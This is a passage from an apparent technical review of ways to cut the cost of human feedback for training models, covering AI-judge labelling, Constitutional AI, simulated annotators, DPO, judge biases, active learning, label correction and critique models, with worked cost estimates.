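Some of the difficulty moves from the person to the software. A human wrist can turn in ways that a robot's can't, and a video of someone tightening a lid doesn't record how hard they grip. The important figure for a small group is therefore the cost per recording that a robot can learn from. Suppose, for illustration, that a person paid $20 an hour makes 30 usable recordings an hour by remote control, or 90 with a handheld gripper, of which the robot can reproduce two-thirds. The handheld gripper triples the number of recordings but only halves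 the wage cost per usable recording, from 67 cents to 33 cents. If the robot could reproduce only a third of the handheld recordings, there would be no saving. A group can measure its own rates in an afternoon's trial before it commits to a device.

Asking people a better question can also reduce the skill they need to teach. Besides their study in the atrium, Yu and colleagues showed recordings of a robot making tea to 36 people from Prolific. Half rated the robot's performance from 0 to 100 as it worked, and the other half estimated what percentage of the task was complete. In one recording, the robot dropped the cup at the start and carried on without it. At the last step, the average rating was 91 for performance and the average estimate was 23 for progress. In another, the robot dropped the cup onto the table instead of placing it carefully but still finished the job, and the averages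 were 63 for performance and 89 for progress.

People who reported progress were much better at showing whether the robot had finished the task. A separate test with 40 crowd workers found no significant difference in time or effort between asking about progress and asking about quality. Progress estimates largely failed to reflect the clumsy handling of the cup, so a project that also requires careful movement would still need to ask about quality.

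## Experiments that replace human judgements with a model's

In AI feedback, a language model replaces the annotator in judging which of two answers is better. Nobody has to recruit or schedule the model, and it can compare a new system's answers on the day they appear. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives people's difficulty in evaluating systems that surpass them at a task as a second motive. AI feedback changes only the source of the comparisons in RLHF. Whether it relieves the shortage of annotators depends on how closely the model's judgements match those of qualified people, and on what was used to build the model.

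### From a prompt to a training label

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, which the researchers tested at Google. For the post about a first date at the beach, the judge receives instructions on what makes a good summary, sometimes a few worked examples, the post with its two summaries, and a final question about which summary is better. The researchers can first ask the judge to explain its thinking, then add that explanation to the prompt before asking for a verdict.

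The software calculates the verdict from the probabilities the judge model assigns to "1" and "2" as its next word. Suppose summary A comes first and the model assigns 60% to "1", 20% to "2" and the rest to other words. The software counts only the two valid answers, so A gets 60/80, or 75%.

The order of the summaries affects the result, so the software runs the comparison again with the order reversed and averages the two scores. If A gets 75% the first time and 45% the second, its average is 60%. A judge that gives 90% to whichever summary comes first will average 50%, which provides no information about which summary is better but doesn't favour either one. On summaries, Google's largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position after a swap in 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so in 56%.

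The label is therefore "A, 60%". The reward model learns from it with this loss:

loss = −0.6 × log P(A preferred) − 0.4 × log P(B preferred)

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the loss is smallest when A's reward is 0.41 higher than B's. The percentages preserve the judge's uncertainty in the training data, whereas a plain label of "A" would keep pushing the two rewards further apart. The rest of training is the same as in ordinary RLHF.

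### Judging by written principles

A model can judge responses by predicting what annotators would choose or by applying written rules. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic took the second approach and wrote 16 principles about harm. Under one principle, the model chooses which of two responses "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give.

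The team used the principles twice. First, a model answered a request meant to provoke a harmful answer, such as one for help with hacking a neighbour's wifi. It criticised its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it, up to four times, and the team fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. Second, the fine-tuned model wrote pairs of answers, and a judge chose the better one in each pair according to a principle. This produced 182,831 comparisons about harm, which the team combined with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness to train one reward model.

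Disagreeing with annotators is a mistake for a judge meant to imitate them, but a judge that applies principles may disagree because the principles require it. Principles are also attractive to a group with few experts. A poisons specialist could write one rule, such as preferring answers that tell a parent to phone the poison centre first, instead of judging thousands of answers. If the rule works badly, the specialist can edit it and the judge can relabel everything.

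Crowd workers judged the resulting model significantly less harmful than models trained on human judgements of harm, but the comparison was somewhat unfair. Bai and colleagues told these workers to prefer an answer that explains its objection over one that dodges the question. The earlier workers, whose choices trained the competing models, had no such instruction and had often rewarded dodging. People following the new instruction might have produced equally good training data, but the team would have had to pay to collect all of it again.

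Training with written principles can also go wrong. When Bai and colleagues trained their model too much, it became harsh, or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers about sensitive subjects. They reduced this by rewriting some principles and making the judge's labels less certain.

### A direct test against human feedback

*Constitutional AI* mixed human and model labels, so it could not show which were better. Lee and colleagues tested this by training one model on the original human labels and another on PaLM 2's labels for the same pairs of answers. They then asked people to compare the two models' answers with each other and with those of a model that had only been fine-tuned. The table shows how often people preferred the first model named in each row, before and after a statistical correction for length.

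| Comparison | Summaries | Corrected for length | Helpful dialogue | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against fine-tuning only | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human feedback against fine-tuning only | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

Neither AI feedback nor human feedback had a significant advantage. In summarization, more than half of each method's lead over fine-tuning alone came from longer summaries. In a third task, avoiding harmful answers, people judged 88% of answers harmless after AI feedback, 76% after human feedback and 64% after fine-tuning alone. The human labels for this task may have been inconsistent, since a reward model trained on them correctly predicted only 72% of other human choices.

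These results are dated, because PaLM 2 is from 2023 and much stronger judges are now available. They also concern tasks that most careful adults can do. Lee and colleagues write that trained human experts should remain the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

PaLM 2 agreed with the human labels on 78% of summary pairs, slightly more than the 73% to 77% agreement that Stiennon and colleagues reported among people. The 78% makes PaLM 2 look like a better judge than it was, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the human annotator had been confident, which are probably easier.

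Their calculation of cost is simple. Each prompt had 830 tokens on average and each explanation 61, and the judge saw every pair twice:

2 × (830 × $0.03/1,000 + 61 × $0.06/1,000) = $0.057, or about $0.06

For people, they used the price of Google's labelling service, about 11 cents for 50 words. A post with two summaries has 304 words:

304 × $0.11/50 = $0.67

The model's label is nearly 12 times cheaper. Lee and colleagues point out that this comparison omits the costs of training annotators and setting up the model, as well as the difference in price between experts and crowd workers. The 6-cent figure is based on GPT-4's price, although PaLM 2 supplied the labels.

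The first two omissions make AI feedback's savings on difficult work look smaller than they are. In the earlier example of long answers, a human comparison cost $13.83 at $20 an hour, about 20 times the 67 cents here. Omitting the cost of setting up the model makes the savings look larger than they are. To choose a prompt, Lee and colleagues tested several on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task that people had already labelled. A group without such labels would have to buy them, and 3,000 would cost about $2,000 at 67 cents each. This would reduce the saving from 91% to 61% for a project of 10,000 comparisons, and to 88% for one of 100,000.

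A smaller test set would often be enough, because the choice of prompt made little difference. With the best prompt for summaries, the model's judgements matched people's only two percentage points more often than with the simplest one. Adding eight worked examples to detailed instructions even reduced agreement, from 77% to 70%.

Lee and colleagues also avoided the problem of comparisons going out of date. They dropped the reward model and had the judge score every new answer from 1 to 10 during training, which no human workforce could do. The scores therefore always applied to what the current model wrote. When their smallest PaLM 2 model was the judge, people preferred the resulting summaries to the fine-tuned model's 74% of the time, compared with 68% when the same judge's labels were used to train a reward model.

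### Simulated annotators for choosing a method

A group may also want a model's judgements to find out which training method works before it pays people. For this purpose, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, built 13 simulated annotators from several commercial models and different prompts. They also reversed a quarter of the training labels at random to imitate human inconsistency. A thousand simulated labels cost $6, compared with $300 from crowd workers.

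Like the simulated teachers in robotics, these annotators are useful if they rank methods in the right order. Dubois and colleagues ranked models twice, once with simulated annotators training and judging them and once with people doing both. The rank correlation was 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. That figure includes ready-made models such as GPT-4 and the untuned LLaMA 7B, which differ so much in quality that almost any judge would order them correctly. Without them, the correlation was 0.94.

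The 0.94 comes from ranking six models. Only two models, adjacent in the ranking, swapped places, and neither had learned from preferences. The four methods that did use preferences ranked in the same order in simulation and on human data. Four methods would match by chance one time in 24, so the evidence is encouraging but thin. Dubois and colleagues also dropped two methods that did badly in simulation without testing them on human data, so they could not tell whether either would have done well there.

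The random errors mattered because, with them, too much training against the reward model's score made answers worse, as it did with human annotators. With a single GPT-4 judge, answers did not get worse, so a team relying on it would have trained for too long.

The noise is harmful for training a model that people will use. The next table shows how often people preferred each model's answers to those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model.

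| Source of the preference labels | Preferred by people |
|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 44% |
| 13 noisy simulated annotators | 43% |
| One GPT-4 judge | 50% |
| Crowd workers | 55% |

GPT-4's labels thus gave a little over half the improvement that human labels gave, whereas Lee and colleagues found no gap. Chance may explain part of the difference, since with 805 test questions each percentage has a standard error of nearly 2 points. The human labels also had an advantage because Dubois and colleagues used the same pool of crowd workers to label the training data and to judge the final models. A model trained on the preferences of one pool of workers will probably do well when workers from that pool judge it.

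### Sending some items to people

People and models make different mistakes, so a mixture of their labels may be better than either kind alone. The obvious way to divide the work is to have people label whatever the model is unsure about. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes another way, developed at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory that publishes its models and data.

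The Ai2 team collected more than 10,000 pairs of answers with labels from both crowd workers and GPT-4. They mixed the two sets of labels in many ways, trained a reward model on each mixture, and recorded its score on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. They then fitted a regression to predict the score from the kinds of items that people had labelled, such as long prompts or pairs of similar answers. This let them compare thousands of possible mixtures without training a reward model on each.

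The best mixture needed human labels for only about 37% of the items to beat the fully human-labelled dataset. Human labels helped most when the request raised a moderate safety concern or contained a moderate number of goals and constraints. Miranda suggests that simple items don't need a person, and that the most complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for the model.

In the earlier example of 10,000 comparisons by specialists, using people for 37% of the items would cut the cost from $626,000 to about $251,000. But nobody has shown that the same share would be right for specialists. Ai2's annotators were crowd workers, and a model may be weakest on the complex medical or legal items that this formula would assign to it. The team also needed a human label and a model label for every item before it could learn the formula, so a group that can't reuse Ai2's formula saves nothing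 on its first dataset.

The formula is meant to produce a high RewardBench score, which is also how the team measured success. But a more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better final model. Lee and colleagues trained two reward models to judge summaries. One matched human choices 77.9% of the time and the other 74.2%, yet people preferred the summaries from the model trained with the less accurate one.

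People can also use a model as an assistant. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) measures how often several labelling methods agree with a trusted set of human labels, giving two rates for each method. People working alone reached 81% and 76%. People who guided a language model reached 87% and 77%, and adding similar examples that had already been labelled raised the rates to 93% and 84%. The model helped most on objective questions, where it could look up facts. Qualified people are still needed, but this help may let them judge items slightly outside their own knowledge.

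### What makers of open models do

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes how Ai2 trained a family of open models. For each prompt, four models wrote answers, and GPT-4o scored every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. The answer with the highest average score became the preferred one, and a randomly chosen lower-scoring answer became the rejected one. Ai2 trained the smaller Tülu 3 model on 271,409 such pairs.

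*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of GPT-4o's labels at about $10,000, or just under 4 cents a pair. Paying people to label the same pairs would have cost between $1.1 million and $1.9 million, at the $4.23 to $7.05 per comparison that Lambert's estimate for Llama 2 implies. That is more than most university grants would cover, whereas $10,000 is about half of what Kirk and colleagues paid their participants.

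The Tülu team tried five models as judges on the same 10,000 prompts. Models trained on the judges' labels averaged between 56.6 and 57.3 on a set of benchmarks. GPT-4o's labels gave the highest average, but those from Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone can download, scored only 0.1 lower. The team chose GPT-4o because it was easy to use, cost less per request and could process large batches quickly.

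Tülu 3 and its successors learn from pairs of answers by direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. RLHF's penalty compares an answer's current probability with the probability it had after fine-tuning. DPO uses the same expression as the answer's reward in the Bradley–Terry formula. Training raises the preferred answer's reward relative to the rejected one's, so the model becomes more likely to write the preferred answer and less likely to write the rejected one.

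Geng and colleagues then showed that the Tülu recipe might work without a judge. They had a small model with 3 billion parameters write every preferred answer and an even smaller one with 1.5 billion write every rejected answer. Nobody checked which answer was better; they assumed the larger model's usually would be. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs matched Tülu 3 on a set of 11 benchmarks, even though before this training it was already at least as capable as the model that wrote the preferred answers.

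Geng and colleagues ran a simpler experiment that helps explain this. Their model initially used an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. When they trained it to imitate answers with three headings, the average fell to 4.4. When they trained it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, the average rose to 81, because the pairs taught it that more headings are better without indicating a limit. Comparing two poor answers can therefore improve a model, but a team still has to check that the change hasn't gone too far.

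*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a later Ai2 model family, adopts this method because further imitation of Qwen3 32B, one of the few open models with visible reasoning, had begun to make Olmo 3 worse. Qwen's answers became useful again when paired with worse ones. The team also uses preference training mainly to improve reasoning, whereas earlier work used it to match human tastes.

The shortcut may not work everywhere. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tests it on smaller models. Five datasets, each from a single pair of models, raised Qwen2 1.5B's average benchmark score by 0.55 points, while the more varied preference data that Ai2 had made for one of its own models raised it by 3.18 points. Variety in the answers may therefore matter as much as the difference in quality between them.

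Most of these benchmarks cover subjects such as mathematics and programming, where questions have correct answers. They provide little evidence about whether a patient would understand an answer or a lawyer would approve of it. Openly documented human preference data is also scarce. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the best examples.

### Length, order and familiar style

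Model judges have some of the same weaknesses as people. In *AlpacaFarm*, both the crowd workers and the simulated annotators favoured longer answers. When the system chose whichever of 16 answers a reward model scored highest, the average length of its answers rose from 278 to 570 characters.

A preference model can lose much of the value of its labels if it learns to favour longer answers. Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, trained a preference model for a Russian company on answers from many other language models, then tested it on answers from their own. It had mostly learned to prefer longer summaries, agreeing with their human assessors in 72% of the pairs where the assessors preferred the longer summary but in only 34% of those where they preferred the shorter one.

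A judge might also favour text that resembles its own. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah, 2026) tested one possible cause, that training leads models to prefer more predictable text as well as write it. The study followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through fine-tuning and DPO, as both writers and judges of short stories. Training made their stories more predictable to a model from the opposite family, by 7% to 9% in one family and about 24% in the other. Yet no judge's preference for the more predictable story grew by even one percentage point. Training did make the judges more sensitive to length and to the order of the stories. For small models judging fiction, length and order are therefore the more urgent problems, though larger judges may still favour their own style in other ways.

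Both biases have workable remedies. Averaging over the two orders takes one extra request. For length, the Tülu team divided DPO's reward by the number of tokens in the answer, so that a long answer gains nothing from its length alone. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) describes a more direct remedy, which finds the patterns of internal activity behind a judge's length and position biases and switches them off. It requires access to the model's internals, so a group that rents its judge from a company can't use it. The same technique could also strengthen a bias.

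### Specialist subjects

AI feedback is most in doubt in the subjects where qualified annotators are scarcest. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is indirect. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes a test in which a judge model sees the beginning of a text and must pick the good continuation over a deliberately damaged one. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from late 2024, was right 84.8% of the time on Wikipedia articles, but 72.7% on scientific papers and 66.0% on technical questions and answers, where guessing gives 50%. The judges tended to choose the continuation that seemed more finished, even when it fitted the context less well.

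Recognising damaged text is very different from checking a diagnosis, and newer models would probably score higher. The type of mistake is still relevant, because a wrong medical answer can also seem complete. Additional training on examples of the task improved the judges, so a group with few experts could have them provide examples to train a model judge instead of labelling everything. The group would then need some expert labels to test whether the training had worked.

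Better instructions may have limited value. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) examines how fully written criteria capture what people in different fields prefer. Switching between judge models of 12 to 27 billion parameters changed the result by a few hundredths at most. If the criteria miss part of what a field values, a somewhat better judge can't supply it. Experts may be unable to put some of their standards into words, and their actual choices remain the best source for those standards.

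### Minority views

Suppose 70 of 100 patients prefer a short, blunt answer about a test result and 30 prefer a gentler one. If the patients label the answers themselves, the dataset contains 30 votes for the gentler answer. If a model that always predicts the majority preference replaces them, all 100 votes go to the blunt answer, and readers of the dataset can't tell that some patients prefer the gentler one.

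Some measurements suggest that model judges disagree less than people do. In *AlpacaFarm*, a single human label differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time, compared with 10% for repeated labels from one GPT-4 prompt and 26% for the 13 simulated annotators before random errors were added. Mixing judges restores some variety, but differences between prompts are not the same as differences between age groups or countries, and random errors don't represent any group's views.

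Human labels don't solve this by themselves. If a reward model learns from all 100 votes, it scores the blunt answer 0.85 higher, and reinforcement learning will then push the model towards blunt answers for everyone. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes many pairs on which even trained annotators could not decide, and questions whether a single reward model can represent such varied preferences. But with human data, a team can separate the groups later if it has recorded who gave each label, as Kirk and colleagues did for PRISM. It can then use a model for questions on which the groups agree and spend its budget for human labels on the others.

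### Whether the dependence only moves

Critics can argue that AI feedback only hides the need for human data. The judging model can compare two answers because its developer has already paid people to teach it. Lee and colleagues note that training a reward model on another model's labels is a form of distillation, which copies one model's abilities into another. A group that pays 4 cents for a GPT-4o label is relying on human annotation that OpenAI has already paid for.

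In *Constitutional AI*, a model produced the harm labels, but people wrote 42,496 of the provocative requests and made all the helpfulness comparisons, which were 43% of the comparisons used. The model that wrote the first answers had also learned from human feedback.

However, a judge doesn't always need the most expensive kind of human data. In most of their experiments, Bai and colleagues used a judge that had learned only from ordinary text, without any demonstrations or preference labels. Lee and colleagues' judges had learned to follow instructions but had no reinforcement learning from preferences. A judge with so little training may need to be large, though. Bai and colleagues' had 52 billion parameters, and *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* reports that the untuned models it tested could not apply written criteria at all.

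Even if a model's ability to judge comes from human data, that is little reason for a small group to avoid using one. Human data that a large company bought once can serve thousands of later projects, which spreads the fixed cost more widely than any university could alone. But the group gives up control, because the owner of a commercial model can raise its price, withdraw it, or forbid customers to train competing models on its output. Lee and colleagues warn that others may not be able to reproduce their results exactly, because Google can change the PaLM 2 models it offers. The Tülu team had to replace some of the models in an earlier recipe because they were no longer available.

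A downloadable judge model avoids most of this, since nobody can withdraw a copy that a group already has, although its licence may set conditions. In the Tülu team's test, the best downloadable judge was almost as good as GPT-4o. Buying judgements from people can also bring restrictions, because vendors' contracts often limit the release of data.

It is harder to do without people when a group needs knowledge that the judge model lacks, such as a hospital's new procedure or the habits of patients in one region. Somebody has to supply that knowledge and check that the trained model uses it. Checking takes far less labour than labelling. Dubois and colleagues paid crowd workers $3,000 to label their training pairs, but only $242 each time they tested a model on 805 questions. If each question or pair took ten minutes, specialists would need about 134 hours for such a test and 1,667 hours to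 label 10,000 pairs once. Twenty specialists who can each spare three hours a week would finish the test in just over two weeks.

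## Experiments that make expert time go further

The twenty specialists in the earlier example can make about 360 ten-minute judgements a week. A group that can't find more specialists can try to get more out of those judgements by choosing carefully which items they judge, or by having a model or less expert people do part of the work.

### Choosing what to label

Active learning sends people the items whose labels should teach the model most. Suppose a reward model has already learned something about summaries of the post on the first date. In one pair, only one summary mentions the date, and the model gives a 95% probability that people will choose it. In another pair, one summary invents a picnic and the other leaves out the beach, and the model gives 50%. Information theory measures how much a label can be expected to add, in bits:

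H = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

This comes to 0.29 bits for the first pair and 1 bit for the second. A label for the pair with the picnic therefore provides about three and a half times as much information as a label for the other.

The rule can go wrong in two ways. A probability of 50% may mean that the model hasn't yet learned what people think or that people are split, in which case one more label adds little. The rule also never selects a pair that the model is confident but wrong about.

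Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, compared active selection with random choice for language models that learn from comparisons of their own latest answers. Their method first picks the prompts on which the model's answers are least predictable, then picks from those the pairs of answers with the largest gap in reward. This second step reverses the rule above, since it selects pairs where the model rates one answer much higher than the other and a label could overturn that ranking.

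When Qwen3 1.7B, a small model, was trained on labels from any of three other models, active selection had no significant advantage over choosing the same number of labels at random, and it did worse when GPT-5 mini supplied them. Each round also took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that a model's fresh answers are already varied enough for a random sample to work well. The one exception they found was in training Gemma 2B to avoid harmful answers. With random selection, its scores on general benchmarks fell by 10 to 12 points on average because some runs collapsed, while with active selection they fell by almost nothing.

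The extra computing time would hardly matter if each label cost $60 of a specialist's time. The lack of improvement matters more, but Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, on general conversation, with labels from models. When Hou and Eiben's simulated robots requested demonstrations, people spent less than half as much time teaching them. Those robots started with no knowledge of the task, whereas a language model has been trained on a great deal of text before anyone labels anything. Active learning may therefore help more in a field that the model has learned little about. Theorists are still working on better selection rules, such as the one in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), which has a guarantee on the number of labels it needs.

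### Correcting a model's labels

Another approach is to let a model label everything and ask people to correct only the labels that look wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, a study mostly by Microsoft researchers, do this in repeated rounds:

1. GPT-4o reads a description of the task and some criteria, and picks the better answer in every pair.
2. A reward model trains on these labels. For each pair, software then takes the reward of the answer GPT-4o chose and subtracts the reward of the one it rejected.
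3. The software sorts the pairs by this difference. A large positive number means that the label fits the pattern in the rest of the data. A number near zero or below means that it doesn't.
4. At the very bottom of the list, the software reverses the labels without asking anyone. People label the pairs just above.
5. A new reward model trains on the people's labels, each repeated four times, and on those of GPT-4o's labels that fit best. The cycle then starts again from the sorting.

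Suppose GPT-4o usually picks summaries that mention the date, but in one pair it picked the summary that doesn't. The reward model has learned the usual pattern from thousands of other pairs, so it might score the chosen summary 0.5 and the rejected one 1.5. The difference is −1, and the pair goes to a person.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on two public datasets: Anthropic's comparisons for helpful and harmless answers, and Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of Reddit summaries. They ran the rounds on a random quarter of each dataset and used the last reward model to label the rest.

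| | Helpful and harmless answers | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the dataset | 161,000 | 93,000 |
| Human labels used | 6%, or about 9,700 | 7%, or about 6,500 |
| Accuracy with GPT-4o's labels alone | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy after the corrections | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Final model beats the fine-tuned one: GPT-4o's labels | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| The same, with as many human labels at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
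| The same, with RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| The same, with human labels throughout | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The human labels were necessary. In a separate test that started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, accuracy on Anthropic's data was about 76% after five rounds without human labels, compared with 88% with them. Human labels alone weren't enough, though. When Xu and colleagues kept them but stopped repeating them and stopped filtering the model's labels, accuracy again stayed at 76%.

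Xu and colleagues tested the method with labels already in the datasets instead of recruiting new annotators. They first cleaned the labels by training a reward model on all of them and reversing those that conflicted with its predictions. This changed 25% of the labels in one dataset and 20% in the other. The simulated human corrections were therefore unusually consistent, and each drew on the whole labelled dataset. Real annotators would make mistakes, probably most often on the hard pairs that the method sends them. Ai2's mixture of human and model labels used crowd workers' actual choices, and needed people to label 37% of the items.

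Mistakes that GPT-4o makes consistently are harder to catch. If it always prefers the more fluent of two medical answers, the reward model learns to score that answer much higher than the other, and nobody checks those pairs. Xu and colleagues guard against this by showing people a small sample from the top of the list, under 0.1% of the data. A gross misunderstanding would show up in that sample, but a preference that picks the wrong answer in one pair out of twenty might not.

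The percentages also make the method sound cheaper than it is. With specialists at $110 an hour, the earlier cost formula gives about $9.6 million for labelling all 161,000 pairs and $606,000 for labelling 9,700 of them. That saves about $9 million for a company that would have labelled everything, but $606,000 is nearly the price of the earlier 10,000-comparison project. A group that can afford only 600 labels can't assume that labelling 6% of a 10,000-pair dataset will work as well. When Xu and colleagues ran the rounds on an eighth of the data, about 20,000 pairs in the larger dataset, they found signs that accuracy would stop improving earlier.

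### Fewer labels or better ones

In 2023, the language model LIMA became the standard example used to argue for small datasets. It learned to answer users from 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Its developers argued that a model gets almost all its knowledge from the text it is first trained on, so fine-tuning mainly has to teach it a style. Meta had a similar experience with demonstrations for Llama 2 that year, though it still bought comparisons in bulk. Oh and colleagues also consider the success of random selection consistent with the LIMA developers' claim, because the choice of examples matters little if fine-tuning mostly changes style. A hospital that wants a model to follow its own procedures has to teach content as well, and 1,000 examples may not cover that content.

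*Skywork-Reward-V2* used a modest number of careful human labels to sort through 40 million comparisons gathered from more than 40 public sources, and kept 26 million of them.

In the first stage, annotators label a small set of pairs under strict rules, language models label a larger set, and a reward model trains on the larger set. The team then finds human-labelled pairs that the reward model gets wrong and, for each mistake, fetches up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. Language models label these new pairs, using the most similar human-labelled pairs as examples in the prompt. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs. In the second stage, which needs no people, the reward model checks the published labels of the remaining pairs, and language models relabel the pairs whose labels don't match its predictions. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs,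 provides another check.

In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model. The reward model kept improving as the team added checked pairs. This qualifies the lesson that people often draw from LIMA, because more data does help when the labels are right, although LIMA was trained on demonstrations rather than comparisons.

In a smaller, single-round experiment, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 points when human annotators filtered them. Another test varied the resources available to the annotators.

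| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new data (starting model) | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for each pair | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and a full set of rules | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The same annotators worked under all three conditions, on different sets of pairs. Those sets could differ by up to 0.6 points, so chance may explain the gain of 0.4 but not the gain of 3.2. A group short of experts may therefore benefit more from equipping its annotators than from replacing them. The rules required annotators to use a search engine for factual claims and to have a model run any code, which slows each judgement. They also forbade letting a model make the decision.

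### Stretching demonstrations

A small amount of human work can also make a large collection of demonstrations usable. The web holds a vast amount of video of people playing Minecraft, a game about mining and building, but a model can't imitate these players directly because the videos don't record which keys they pressed. For its Video PreTraining project (2022), OpenAI paid contractors to play while software recorded their keys and mouse movements. It then trained a model on these recordings to infer a player's actions from video. This is much easier than deciding what to do next, because the model can use the frames after each action as well as those before it. If a block breaks, for example, the player was probably holding down the mouse button. OpenAI used this model to label the web videos, then trained a second model to play by imitating them.

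The contractors did not have to be the best players, because much of the skill came from people who had put their videos online for other reasons. The method only works if many recordings of skilled people already exist and their actions have visible effects. Programmers and architects work on screens, so it might suit them if they agreed to share recordings. It suits physiotherapists less, because video doesn't record the force they apply.

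### Sending experts to disputed items

Expert time may go further still if experts improve the instructions that models follow, since one better instruction affects every item. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this idea in a project that sorts what mathematics tutors say to pupils into 30 categories. Two education researchers had written a codebook that defines each category and gives examples. Six language models from different companies used the first version to label 6,595 tutor remarks.

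He and colleagues measured disagreement about each remark with a version of the formula for uncertainty:

D = −Σ p × log₂ p / log₂ n

Here n is the number of models, p is the share of models that chose a given category, and the sum runs over all the categories chosen. If all six models agree, D is 0. If five agree and one differs, D is 0.25. A three-to-three split gives 0.39, and six different answers give 1.

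The experts then spent time on the disputed cases in three different ways, and a language model then revised the codebook. To compare the results, He and colleagues had the six models label 4,032 other remarks with each version of the codebook and checked the combined labels against the experts' own.

| How the codebook was improved | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First version, unchanged | – | 53.4% |
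| A model rewrote it alone | – | 53.1% |
| Experts edited a model's proposed changes | 53 minutes | 52.0–53.7% |
| Experts answered a model's questions | 3 hours | 55.2–60.5% |
| Experts labelled disputed remarks and gave reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts revised it in weekly meetings for six months | About 300 hours, by their own estimate | 57.8% |

The best method used 120 labels with reasons. At $110 an hour, the two experts' time would have cost about $620. Editing the model's draft barely helped, possibly because people find little to object to in a plausible draft but have to make a decision about a disputed case.

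The comparison between 3 hours and 300 is unfair, however. The same two experts did the short exercises after finishing the six months of work, so they already knew which distinctions mattered. They also labelled the disputed remarks only after practising on the other two exercises. From two experts on one project, we can't tell what people new to a task would achieve in three hours. Even with the best codebook, the models were wrong about a third of the time, which may be acceptable for studying tutoring in general but not for advising one pupil.

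Sorting items by disagreement also misses mistakes that all the models share, just as voting misses mistakes that annotators share. Choosing models from different companies helps. In a study by He and colleagues, labels from different companies' models varied much more than labels from one company's models. Asking one model to imitate different experts added little variety. A group can also send its experts a few items on which the models agree, to check for shared mistakes.

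### Starting without data

Most of these savings come from public datasets or from projects already well under way. RLTHF assumes that a general model can already do the task roughly, and the Skywork team had 40 million public comparisons to search. A laboratory that wants to train a model on a rare disease may have neither. A general model may also perform better on the public test sets than in the new field, because the text of those sets has been on the web for years.

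The group also has to find out whether its shortcut works. Xu and colleagues could see accuracy rise each round because they had labels for everything. To measure an accuracy of around 80% to within 3 percentage points, a group needs about 680 labelled test items. If two specialists judge each item, as in the earlier example, the test set costs about $41,000 on top of the fixed costs. Its size depends on the precision the group wants, not on how much the group saves elsewhere. A group that had planned to buy 1,000 labels would spend most of its budget on checking.

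Such a group could start by having its experts label a random sample. It can use part of the sample as the test set and the rest to check whether a general model can label any of the data accurately enough. If the model can't, the group has to pay experts for most of the labels until the model improves.

### Critiques as an aid to judges

The other way to save expert time is to help less expert people judge correctly. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model, CriticGPT, to point out errors in code written by ChatGPT. They compared it with contractors from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

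To test human and AI code reviewers, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code and describe each one. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more of these bugs than the human reviewers did. When the errors were ChatGPT's own rather than inserted, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The researchers think the human reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they lacked knowledge of particular software.

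CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a reviewer to reject good code. Contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many real bugs as the model alone and reported fewer that didn't exist. However, these contractors had real experience in the field and could run the code to check a claim.

A small group that can't train a critic could still copy the method of inserting bugs. An expert who adds an error to a correct answer knows exactly what is wrong with it, so less expert people can check whether a critique mentions that error. This is much easier than finding an unknown error, and McAleese and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other more when they had a description of the bug.

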